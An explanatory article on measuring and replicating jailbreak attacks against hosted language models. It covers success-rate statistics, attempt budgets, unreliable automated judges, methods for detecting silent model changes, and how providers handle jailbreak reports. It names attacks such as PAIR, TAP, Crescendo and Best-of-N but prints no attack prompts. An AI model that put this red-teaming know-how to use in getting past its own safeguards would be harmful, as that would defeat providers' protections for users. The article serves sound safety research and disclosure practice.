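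Deletion also interferes with hashing, because a file with one line missing no longer matches its hash. The team can avoid this by hashing each attempt separately, together with its own random number, and then publishing a single hash of the list of hashes. After the team deletes some attempts, a reviewer can still verify the rest and see how many are gone. The team also has to delete the random number for each deleted attempt, because otherwise someone could recover a short password by hashing guesses.

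Harmful replies that contain no private data are worth keeping because a second judge will need them. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to preserve what an audit requires, handle sensitive outputs appropriately, and protect the people who label them from unnecessary exposure. An encrypted archive with a named custodian would meet the needs for both auditing and safe handling better than publishing or deleting the replies.

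### A companion test on an open-weight model

When a team tests a hosted system, it can also run the same test, with the same prompts, scripts, judge and number of attempts, on an open-weight model that it stores. If a second team later gets only refusals from the hosted system, it can first repeat the test on the stored model. If the success rate there is close to the original, the second team's scripts and judge are probably working, and the refusals need another explanation, such as a fix. If that rate has also fallen sharply, the second team has probably made a mistake and has no reason yet to suspect a fix.

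As well as the weights, the team should store the program that runs the model, the numerical precision, and the template that formats each request. It is also better to keep the original attack code than a description of it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds attacks from published papers as runnable code. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by only 5.7 percentage points on average, but individual rates were as much as 16 points lower or 20 points higher. A reader could easily mistake a gap of that size for a partial fix.

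The companion test works best with an open model on which the attack sometimes succeeds. If the attack never succeeds on that model, the second team can still check its judge and harmless controls, but not whether it has rebuilt the attack correctly.

Even a successful companion test cannot show that the attack ever worked on the hosted system. Some researchers nevertheless test only open models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left out closed models because providers update or withdraw them without notice and often suspend accounts that submit harmful text for judging. Monteuuis and colleagues left them out because jailbreak tests would probably break the providers' terms. Other teams can repeat both studies, but neither provides direct evidence about the hosted systems that most people use.

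### What an attack success rate counts

In many papers, "attack success rate" means the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 64% chance over 20 attempts.

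An attack that works on 5% of attempts can have a reported success rate of 64% if the study tries each request 20 times and counts it as a success when any attempt works. A second team that tries each request once will see a rate of about 5% and may conclude that the provider has fixed the weakness. To prevent this, a study has to state its attempt budget, the number of attempts it allowed for each request.

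Published comparisons have used budgets that differ far more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method could pick the best of 392 replies to each request, while the rival's finished prompt got one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

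Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repeating a request succeeds without any attack. They sent 160 requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method scored 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60%.

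Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna-7B. Under the original rules, one succeeded on 64% of requests and the other on 32%. When the team allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new rules also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

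The formula applies to one request at a time, so using it with an average success rate can mislead. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 5%, but after 20 attempts only about 44% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, not the 64% that the formula gives for a 5% rate. If a study publishes a count for each request, such as "3 of 20", readers can calculate either kind of rate and see how much success varies between requests.

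### A prompt that worked five times in ten

In their May 2026 paper, Monteuuis and colleagues describe using an attack with a published success rate of 80% to produce jailbreak prompts for an open-weight model. When they sent one of these prompts ten times, it worked only five times.

The 80% came from testing the attack on a recent closed model with a filter system, while the 5 of 10 came from repeating a single prompt on an open model. The contrast is a good reason to study repeated attempts, but it isn't evidence that the attack had become weaker or that the published rate was wrong.

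The team tested four known attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: three Llama models from Meta, one Gemma model from Google and one Granite model from IBM. Two versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, served as judges. The requests came from the public collection JailbreakBench. The team ran each attack with five random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices.

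Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). The judge gives *k* verdicts on a prompt, each either 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. CAS is the product of these verdicts, so it is 1 only if all *k* verdicts are 1. The success rate at *k* is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1, and *k* = 1 gives the usual measure. They apply CAS both when an attack selects its prompts and when they evaluate the selected prompts.

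Raising *k* from 1 to 10 at the evaluation stage lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The cause was the judge. At judge temperature zero, where the judge gave the same verdict every time, the rates for one and ten verdicts were identical. At judge temperature 1.0, Crescendo's ten-verdict rate was 32%, compared with 86% at zero. (In their introduction the team describe this gap of 54 points as an inflation of the single-verdict rate, which doesn't match their results.)

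The decline measures how inconsistent the judge was and does not solve the opening puzzle. A target model that refuses on half of the attempts is a different problem from a judge that gives different verdicts on the same borderline reply.

CAS also discards information that a later reader might want. A prompt that works on 80% of independent attempts will succeed ten times in a row only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. Reliability matters to a replicator, but one success may be enough for an attacker who can ask again. Recording the number of successes and attempts lets readers estimate both the prompt's reliability and its chance of succeeding at least once.

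Monteuuis and colleagues ask every study to report *k* at both stages, the judge's temperature and confidence intervals. They consider the target model's temperature less important, since it changed rates by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. That may be reasonable for ranking attacks, but in a comparison before and after a fix, an 18-point change caused by temperature could be mistaken for a partial repair. Researchers should therefore record the temperature whenever the API accepts one. Monteuuis and colleagues also leave open whether their results carry over to hosted models, which have more safety training and undisclosed filters.

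### Telling a change from chance

To see what ten attempts can show, imagine that the 80% had been 8 successes in 10 attempts, with the same prompt on the same hosted system, and that a retest gave 5 of 10. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit such a count. With *p̂* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

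The formula works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where simpler formulas are unreliable. For 8 of 10 it gives a range of about 49% to 94%, which overlaps widely with the range of about 24% to 76% for 5 of 10.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. The two tests together had 13 successes in 20 attempts. If the date made no difference, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as 8 and 5 about 35% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5% before they claim a difference.

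| First test | Retest | 95% interval, first test | 95% interval, retest | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 49–94% | 24–76% | 0.35 |
| 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 49–94% | 0–28% | 0.0007 |
| 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 65–90% | 35–65% | 0.009 |

A drop from 8 of 10 to 5 of 10 therefore doesn't show whether the system changed. If the true rate fell from 80% to 50%, two tests with ten attempts each would produce a p-value below 5% only about 13% of the time. A drop from 8 of 10 to 0 of 10 is strong evidence of a change, because chance would produce such a split only about seven times in 10,000, but the true rate after the fix could still be as high as 28%.

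A study needs about 39 independent attempts before the fix and 39 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 50%, by the standard approximation. Fisher's test is more conservative and needs about 45 each time. The team that retests after the fix can choose its own number of attempts, but it can't add any to the original test. Forty attempts per important prompt before reporting is a reasonable minimum for detecting a partial fix later, though ten may be enough if the first team expects a complete fix.

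The retest would be more informative if the original rate were known very precisely. If thousands of attempts had established an 80% success rate for one prompt on one system, then 5 successes in 10 attempts on the same system would give a p-value of about 0.03. The published 80% in the Monteuuis anecdote can't be used as this baseline because it came from a different model.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent. Forty replies to one prompt give good evidence about that prompt but very little about the attack in general. Five runs on each of ten prompts give less evidence about the attack than one run on each of 50 prompts, because some prompts are easier than others. Attempts sent within the same minute may also share a temporary fault or a routing decision, so a team should spread them over several sessions if it has time.

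Monteuuis and colleagues do not make clear how many prompts their results are based on. In the main text they mention a set of 10, on which one changed verdict moves a rate by ten points, but in the appendix they report 1,000 prompts and 5,000 runs. For an observed rate of 80%, 50 runs would give a confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, while 5,000 would give 79% to 81%. Until the team clarify this, readers should treat the study's smaller differences with caution.

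### Prompts chosen because they worked

Researchers usually try many prompts and publish the ones that worked best. Those prompts tend to do worse on a retest even if the provider has changed nothing, because their original results were partly due to luck.

Suppose a team writes 200 prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%. It tries every prompt ten times and keeps those that succeed at least eight times. About 11 prompts will pass by chance, and the team can report success rates of 80% or more for them. A second team that repeats these prompts will see a rate of about 50%, and may conclude that the provider has partly fixed the problem.

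The remedy is to test the chosen prompts again before reporting them and to publish the rate from the new attempts only. The record should still include the old attempts, marked as the ones used to choose the prompts. Retesting takes extra queries and has to happen before the provider fixes the weakness.

A stricter selection rule also helps. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row before an attack could keep a prompt, the later ten-verdict success rate was 12 to 30 percentage points higher than when they required one. But the verdicts still came from an automated judge, so a prompt can pass because the judge makes the same mistake ten times.

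### How the judge changes the rate

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that almost every jailbreak paper uses an automated judge instead of people to measure its success rate. Two teams with identical model replies can therefore publish very different rates.

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score the replies from eight attacks on three open-weight models. The first only searched for typical refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was the language model Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions. For attacks that translate the request into less common languages, the attack success rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% respectively. The team looked at 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, but they were useless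 to an attacker.

The judges don't differ simply in how strict they are. For a different attack, the classifier reported no successes, while Qwen3-30B reported a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the judges against independent human labels in this study, so the disagreement doesn't show which was right.

Schwinn and colleagues used 6,642 human labels for replies from four open-weight models. On a balanced selection, several common judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was harder than everyday use because the team labelled only replies that another judge had marked as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. A judge that did badly on this set could still do well on an ordinary mixture, but the set is a fair test of the replies that make up a reported success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N had looked like the strongest attack,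 but it was the weakest after the team corrected for false alarms.

False alarms also add up as the number of attempts per request grows. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an attack never works but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, testing each request with 50 independent replies will produce a false success for about 39.5% of requests.

Before and after a fix, even an unchanged judge can produce a false difference. If the true success rate is *α*, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

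TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. They give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

The judge's error rates can also differ between the system before a fix and the system after it. A new style of refusal might be enough to change them. If people label a random sample of replies from each date, the second team can estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately for each date and calculate the true success rate: *α* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). The sample has to include replies that the judge marked as failures, since otherwise nobody can tell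 how many real successes it missed.

A hosted model is a poor choice of judge for this purpose because its provider can change it too. With a stored open-weight judge, the second team can score the old and new replies together in random order, and hide the dates from the people who label the sample.

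## Finding out whether the hosted system has changed

A team whose retest fails can look for evidence, independent of the attack, that the system has changed. Providers publish notices and return technical details with each reply. Outsiders can also send the same harmless requests to a model for months and compare the answers.

### What providers disclose

OpenAI's dated changelog is most useful for ordinary product changes. On 13 January 2026 OpenAI pointed the alias "gpt-realtime-mini", a voice model, to a newer snapshot and named the previous one for customers who still needed it. Researchers could compare the two versions until OpenAI shut down the older one on 23 July. The entries for "chat-latest" are less helpful because five of them, from May to October 2026, give a date but don't describe what changed in the model.

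Security fixes may not appear in the changelog. None of the entries for July or August 2026 mentions the repair to the encrypted reasoning blocks. On 23 October, when OpenAI fixed the flaw that Xint had reported, the only entry was about scheduling tasks for AI agents. The lack of a relevant entry is therefore very weak evidence that the provider fixed nothing.

Model names are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* listed a single name, "gpt-6-astra", under the heading for snapshots. Because the list covers both snapshots and aliases, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI might point the name to newer weights. Anthropic promised more in 2025 than it does now. According to its *All models*, models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. Yet Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient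 Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure faults degraded Claude's replies for weeks that year, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The weights may well have stayed the same, but a researcher testing in those weeks could have received different replies.

A retest has to happen before the retirement date the provider announces. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that existing users can keep using until it is retired but new customers can't use. A second team without an earlier account would be locked out for that whole period, even if the first team still had access.

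According to *AI Model Tracker*, an unofficial list of product changes, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Together AI did something similar with its older Mistral model.

The replies themselves contain some evidence. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, describes a field that names the model and another that gives the reason a reply ended. The reason "content_filter" means that OpenAI's filters removed something, which lets researchers distinguish filtering from a refusal written by the model. An optional third field, the system fingerprint, identifies the "backend configuration" on which the model runs. Researchers could use it to detect changes, but OpenAI had marked it as deprecated by September 2026. In February 2024, a user had already reported in the forum thread *No system fingerprints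 for GPT-4-0613* that the field was empty for this model but not for two others.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, returns a field with the same name. Glama's *System Fingerprint*, a third-party guide, explains that it changes with the model's parameters, the server settings or the infrastructure. If this is right, a new fingerprint shows that something changed but not which of these it was.

| Signal | What it covers | What it can miss |
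|---|---|---|
| Changelog | Any layer the provider decides to mention | Fixes the provider keeps quiet |
| Fixed model name | The weights and, at Anthropic, the model's configuration | Filters, routing and sampling |
| Retirement notice | How long the model will be available | Every change before that date |
| Model name in the reply | Routing to a model with another name | New weights or instructions under the same name |
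| "content_filter" as the reason a reply ended | OpenAI's filters, when they remove content | Refusals by the model, and changes to a filter the request doesn't trigger |
| System fingerprint | The backend, as the provider defines it | Possibly filters and hidden instructions, which OpenAI's definition doesn't mention |

Providers can disclose only the changes they know about. Faults in Anthropic's service went undetected for weeks. Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions three times in 2025. xAI and its staff blamed these changes on rogue employees or a bad update. Outside monitoring can catch changes like these as well as deliberate fixes.

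### Early studies of drift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

GPT-4's lower arithmetic score partly reflected a change in how it responded to the prompt. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version wrote out and the June version skipped. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, and the June version called almost every number composite. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. A single test can therefore show clearly that two versions differ but be misleading about how they differ.

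Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under different names, so they did not detect a silent change, but their study shows that many behaviours can shift together. Between March and June, GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. An update like that could stop a jailbreak even if nobody at OpenAI knew about the jailbreak.

Continuous monitoring started at about the same time. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a growing record of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, collected in daily and monthly tests. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts ChatLog found on common benchmarks were below 5%. Running costs can end such projects. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

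*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares replies directly instead of comparing benchmark scores. The user collects replies to the same prompts from two sources, either two APIs or one API at two dates. The test counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from the same source match each other more closely than replies from different sources, the two sources probably behave differently. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the user repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates it.

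With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of open-weight models with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical change about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (each one model as served by one company) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released.

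In another experiment, more relevant to security fixes, they trained a Llama model further on code, then had it continue Wikipedia articles. After only 42 training steps, the test still detected the change more than half the time. Retraining a model against one kind of request can thus change its answers on unrelated subjects, so harmless probes might reveal the retraining.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different replies from the official ones. The paper also warns that passing the test does not prove two models are the same, because the test compares replies only on the prompts tried.

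### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, December 2025) presents a much cheaper method for APIs that return log probabilities. Two versions of a model may both answer "Yes" to a question, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 70%. The answers are identical, but the log probabilities show the difference after a single token.

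The method works as follows:

1. The monitor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20 of them.
2. It repeats the request *N* times to get a reference sample, and *N* times later to get a second sample. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it receives the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
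3. For each token *i*, the monitor averages the log probabilities within each sample. This evens out hardware noise, which arises because other customers' requests share the same batch and because successive requests may reach different processors.
4. It then calculates the average gap between the two samples over all *n* tokens, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾|. If three tokens have gaps of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.30, for example, *S* is 0.24.
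5. Finally, it mixes all 2*N* replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates *S*, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The letter "x" works as a prompt even though it has nothing to do with security, because fine-tuning (further training) usually changes all of a model's weights. Longer prompts helped very little, with accuracy differing by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens.

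To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some copies for between 1 and 512 steps, using a single conversation per step. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. Because they made every change themselves, they could tell whether each of the method's results was correct.

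They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Share of correct answers to 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
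| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking has a much clearer advantage in cost than in accuracy, where its confidence interval (0.864 to 0.958) overlaps widely with that of the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944). However, it did far better on small changes. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning or the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing became reliable only when half the weights were deleted.

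Changes made with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, were hard for all three methods to detect. After one training step, LoRA had changed one test model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as ordinary fine-tuning had. A provider could therefore fix a weakness with a brief LoRA update without the monitor detecting it.

The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, and one request is not enough for a comparison. For their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 replies with those of the day before. A researcher who needs to know more precisely when a change happened can send requests more often. Twenty an hour would cost about $3 a year.

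Few hosted models return the necessary log probabilities. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers through one API, listed 813 endpoints when the team checked. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, including those for GPT-4.1 and all of xAI's available models. Providers have a security reason to withhold log probabilities, since the attack on hidden dimensions relied on them. Chauvin suggests that providers return them at least for open-weight models and those below the frontier, where theft is less of a concern.

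Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025, for more than four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can check the original weights. The exceptions included Grok 4 and the copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no change, but the team counted only large, sudden shifts to avoid false alarms, so this result doesn't rule out small changes or new filters.

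Nobody confirmed any of these changes. When the team asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. At least one detected change seems trivial. At Chutes, another hosting company, one model's tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to how the system turns tokens into text.

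Providers can also block or evade this method. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token probes impossible there. A dishonest provider could recognise the monitor's requests and keep answering them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk of discovery would discourage this, and they report no case of it. Varying the probes would make this deception harder.

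### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to APIs that return only text. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), looks for "border inputs", which are short inputs for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to start the model's output.

At the lowest temperature, a model normally picks its most likely token every time. But if two tokens are nearly tied, small hardware variations and rounding can change which one it picks, so the same request produces different answers. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

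A low temperature makes a small update easier to detect when two tokens are almost tied. If the model scores two tokens far above the rest and their scores differ by *d*, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)) at temperature *T*. In an exact tie, *d* is zero and each token has a 50% chance. Suppose an update raises *d* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only to 50.25%, and detecting that change would take a huge number of requests. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%. For an input with one clear favourite, the same update would not change the answer.

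To find border inputs, B3IT sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Later it sends five of them three times each and compares the answer frequencies with the reference. One input would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, three new replies will all be the same 25% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening with all five inputs is about 0.1%.

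On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. For models with a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87. The best competing method that needed only text reached 0.88 at $67 a year, about thirty times the price.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. They had left out expensive endpoints, so the figure may not apply to the leading models. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's switch to a larger Mistral model, which outsiders could confirm because the company had announced it. Two others affected the same DeepSeek model at different hosting companies, shortly after Together AI had announced a replacement for that model on its own service. The other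 companies may have made a similar swap, but the probes can't confirm it.

Researchers can't run either method as originally described on GPT-6 Astra. Astra returns no log probabilities, doesn't accept a custom temperature, and doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. B3IT needs to see the first word a model produces, but in a reasoning model that word is part of the reasoning, which OpenAI hides. The B3IT team had the same problem with two open-weight OpenAI models hosted by Amazon, because the API hid their reasoning. For Astra, researchers would have to compare complete replies, as Gao and colleagues did, which costs more and is less sensitive.

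### From a detected change to a fix

Suppose a monitor detects a shift six days after a researcher reports a jailbreak, and the jailbreak no longer works. The chance that the timing is a coincidence depends on how often the system normally changes. At the rate from the log probability study, 0.86 changes a year, random changes would fall in about 1.6% of weeks and 7% of 30-day periods. A coincidence is much more likely with an alias. OpenAI updated "chat-latest" about every 39 days after it first appeared on 5 May 2026, so a shift during a month-long embargo would not be unusual.

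How strongly a shift suggests a fix also depends on how often fixes affect the probes. If, for illustration, half of all fixes affected the probes within a week, a shift in that week would be about 31 times as likely after a fix as without one. If providers mostly used filters and only one fix in twenty affected the probes, a shift would be only about four times as likely. Nobody has published the true share of security fixes that affect such probes.

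Filters are the main change that probes can miss. New weights or an extra sentence in the hidden instructions affect every request, but a filter or routing rule may act only on the requests it was built to catch. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5 targets one technique, so a probe such as the letter "x" would pass through it and reach the same model as before. A monitor can also miss a rule that applies only to another account. So if a retest fails while the probe results stay the same, that is not evidence that the original finding was wrong.

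Researchers can partly close this gap by regularly sending harmless questions on the same topic as the attack, along with the original harmful requests in plain wording, and recording how many the filters block. If the share of blocked questions jumps while the answers to "x" stay the same, a new or stricter filter is the likely cause. A very precise filter might not affect even these probes, in which case only the attack itself would reveal it.

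The table is for cases where monitoring began before the report and both teams made enough attempts to tell a real drop in the success rate from chance.

| Harmless probes | Retest of the attack | What the combination supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift soon after the report | Fails, or succeeds much less often | The system changed, and a fix is a good explanation, especially for a model that rarely changes | An unrelated update may have stopped the attack, or the original claim may have been wrong |
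| Shift before the provider received the report | Fails | An earlier change may have stopped the attack, but not as a response to this report | The provider may have heard of the weakness from someone else or added a filter later |
| Shift soon after the report | Succeeds about as often as before | The weakness existed and is still there | The provider may have tried to fix it without success, or the shift may have another cause |
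| No shift | Fails | Little by itself: a targeted filter, a routing rule or an account rule would all fit | A change too small to detect, a mistake in the retest, or an original claim that was wrong |
| No shift | Succeeds about as often as before | The finding holds, and there is no sign of a fix | The provider may have changed the system only in other regions or for other accounts |
| No earlier data to compare | Fails | Nothing about when or whether the system changed | All the explanations for a failed replication |

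A successful retest is easier to interpret than a failed one because it confirms the weakness regardless of the probe results. After a failed retest, the probe results can make it more or less plausible that the provider fixed the weakness, but they can't show that the attack ever worked.

Providers could remove some of the doubt by supplying cryptographic proofs that a reply came from a particular model. One such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a commercial service. TOPLOC is much faster, but all such schemes need the provider's cooperation. The proofs also wouldn't show whether a filter had changed.

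For now, researchers need to start monitoring before they report a weakness, because they can't collect the system's earlier replies afterwards. Probing for a few weeks beforehand also shows how often the system changes when nobody has reported anything. A record kept by someone outside the research team would be more convincing, since the team has an interest in finding a change. Chauvin and his colleagues still monitor many APIs and plan a website with live results, which could give later replicators an independent record for the models it covers.

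## Reporting the weakness and agreeing what may be published

Researchers' choice of where to report a weakness can determine whether anyone else can check the finding. Anthropic, for example, lets researchers publish one kind of jailbreak once both sides have agreed on a date, but forbids them to publish another kind without its consent, even after a fix. Researchers should agree on publication terms before they send the details, because the provider can fix the weakness as soon as it has the details.

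### Where to send the report

Providers treat conventional security flaws and jailbreaks differently. A conventional flaw gives someone unauthorised access to data, accounts or systems, whereas a jailbreak often doesn't affect anyone else's data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all accept reports of conventional flaws, but their arrangements for jailbreaks range from a paid programme to a feedback button.

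OpenAI pays for valid reports of conventional flaws through a bug bounty programme on the platform Bugcrowd. Under the programme's July 2024 terms, reporters must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a second public programme for risks specific to AI, such as text that hijacks a user's AI agent, or replies that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme too, but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join.

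Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy covers technical flaws in the company's own systems. On the bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic tells people who report them that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. A separate bounty pays for jailbreaks of the company's safety filters, and Anthropic grades these reports with an internal rubric. In 2026 it added an open programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Users can report other jailbreaks to Anthropic by email.

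Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Google relies on feedback tools in its products, which let users mark a reply as unsafe or file a legal complaint. Neither form has room to describe how a jailbreak works, and Google doesn't promise to act. xAI refers people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply.

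| Provider | Conventional security flaws | Jailbreaks | Terms for publishing a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty | Private campaigns on some harms | A confidentiality agreement covers everything in the campaigns |
| Anthropic | Public bounty | Bounty for accepted applicants; open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; email address | Bounty: only with Anthropic's consent. Cyber programme: after agreeing on the timing |
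| Google | Public bounty | Feedback tools in its products | None stated in the tools |
| Meta | Public bounty | Excluded from its programme | No programme, so no terms |
| xAI | Public bounty | Email address | None stated in the bounty's referral to that address |

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) collects the reasons Google, Meta and OpenAI have given in their policies for excluding jailbreaks or other problems with model behaviour. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Meta cited problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI said such issues are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

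Meta's objection is the weakest, since researchers can report a success rate. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time. With ten attempts, at least nine would have to succeed for the whole 95% interval to lie above that threshold. Google is probably right that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, but Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 suggests that a provider can block a particular technique soon after a report.

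Many smaller companies don't address the question at all. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They classed 46 companies (17%) as proactive because they explain how to report AI problems, 115 (44%) as silent because their policies don't mention AI, and 103 (39%) as restrictive. Only seven of the restrictive companies expressly refused reports about AI. For the other 96, the team could find no channel for any kind of security report.

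The proactive companies, which include Google and Meta, don't necessarily accept jailbreaks either. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks in the policies, and only three companies treated them as eligible. The study covers policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their newer programmes, and it can't show how companies handle the reports they receive. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched AI flaws, for example, even though its policy doesn't mention them.

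### One report for several providers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a conscientious researcher may have to report it many times. To address this problem, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, proposes a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and bounties that cover more than security. It also proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

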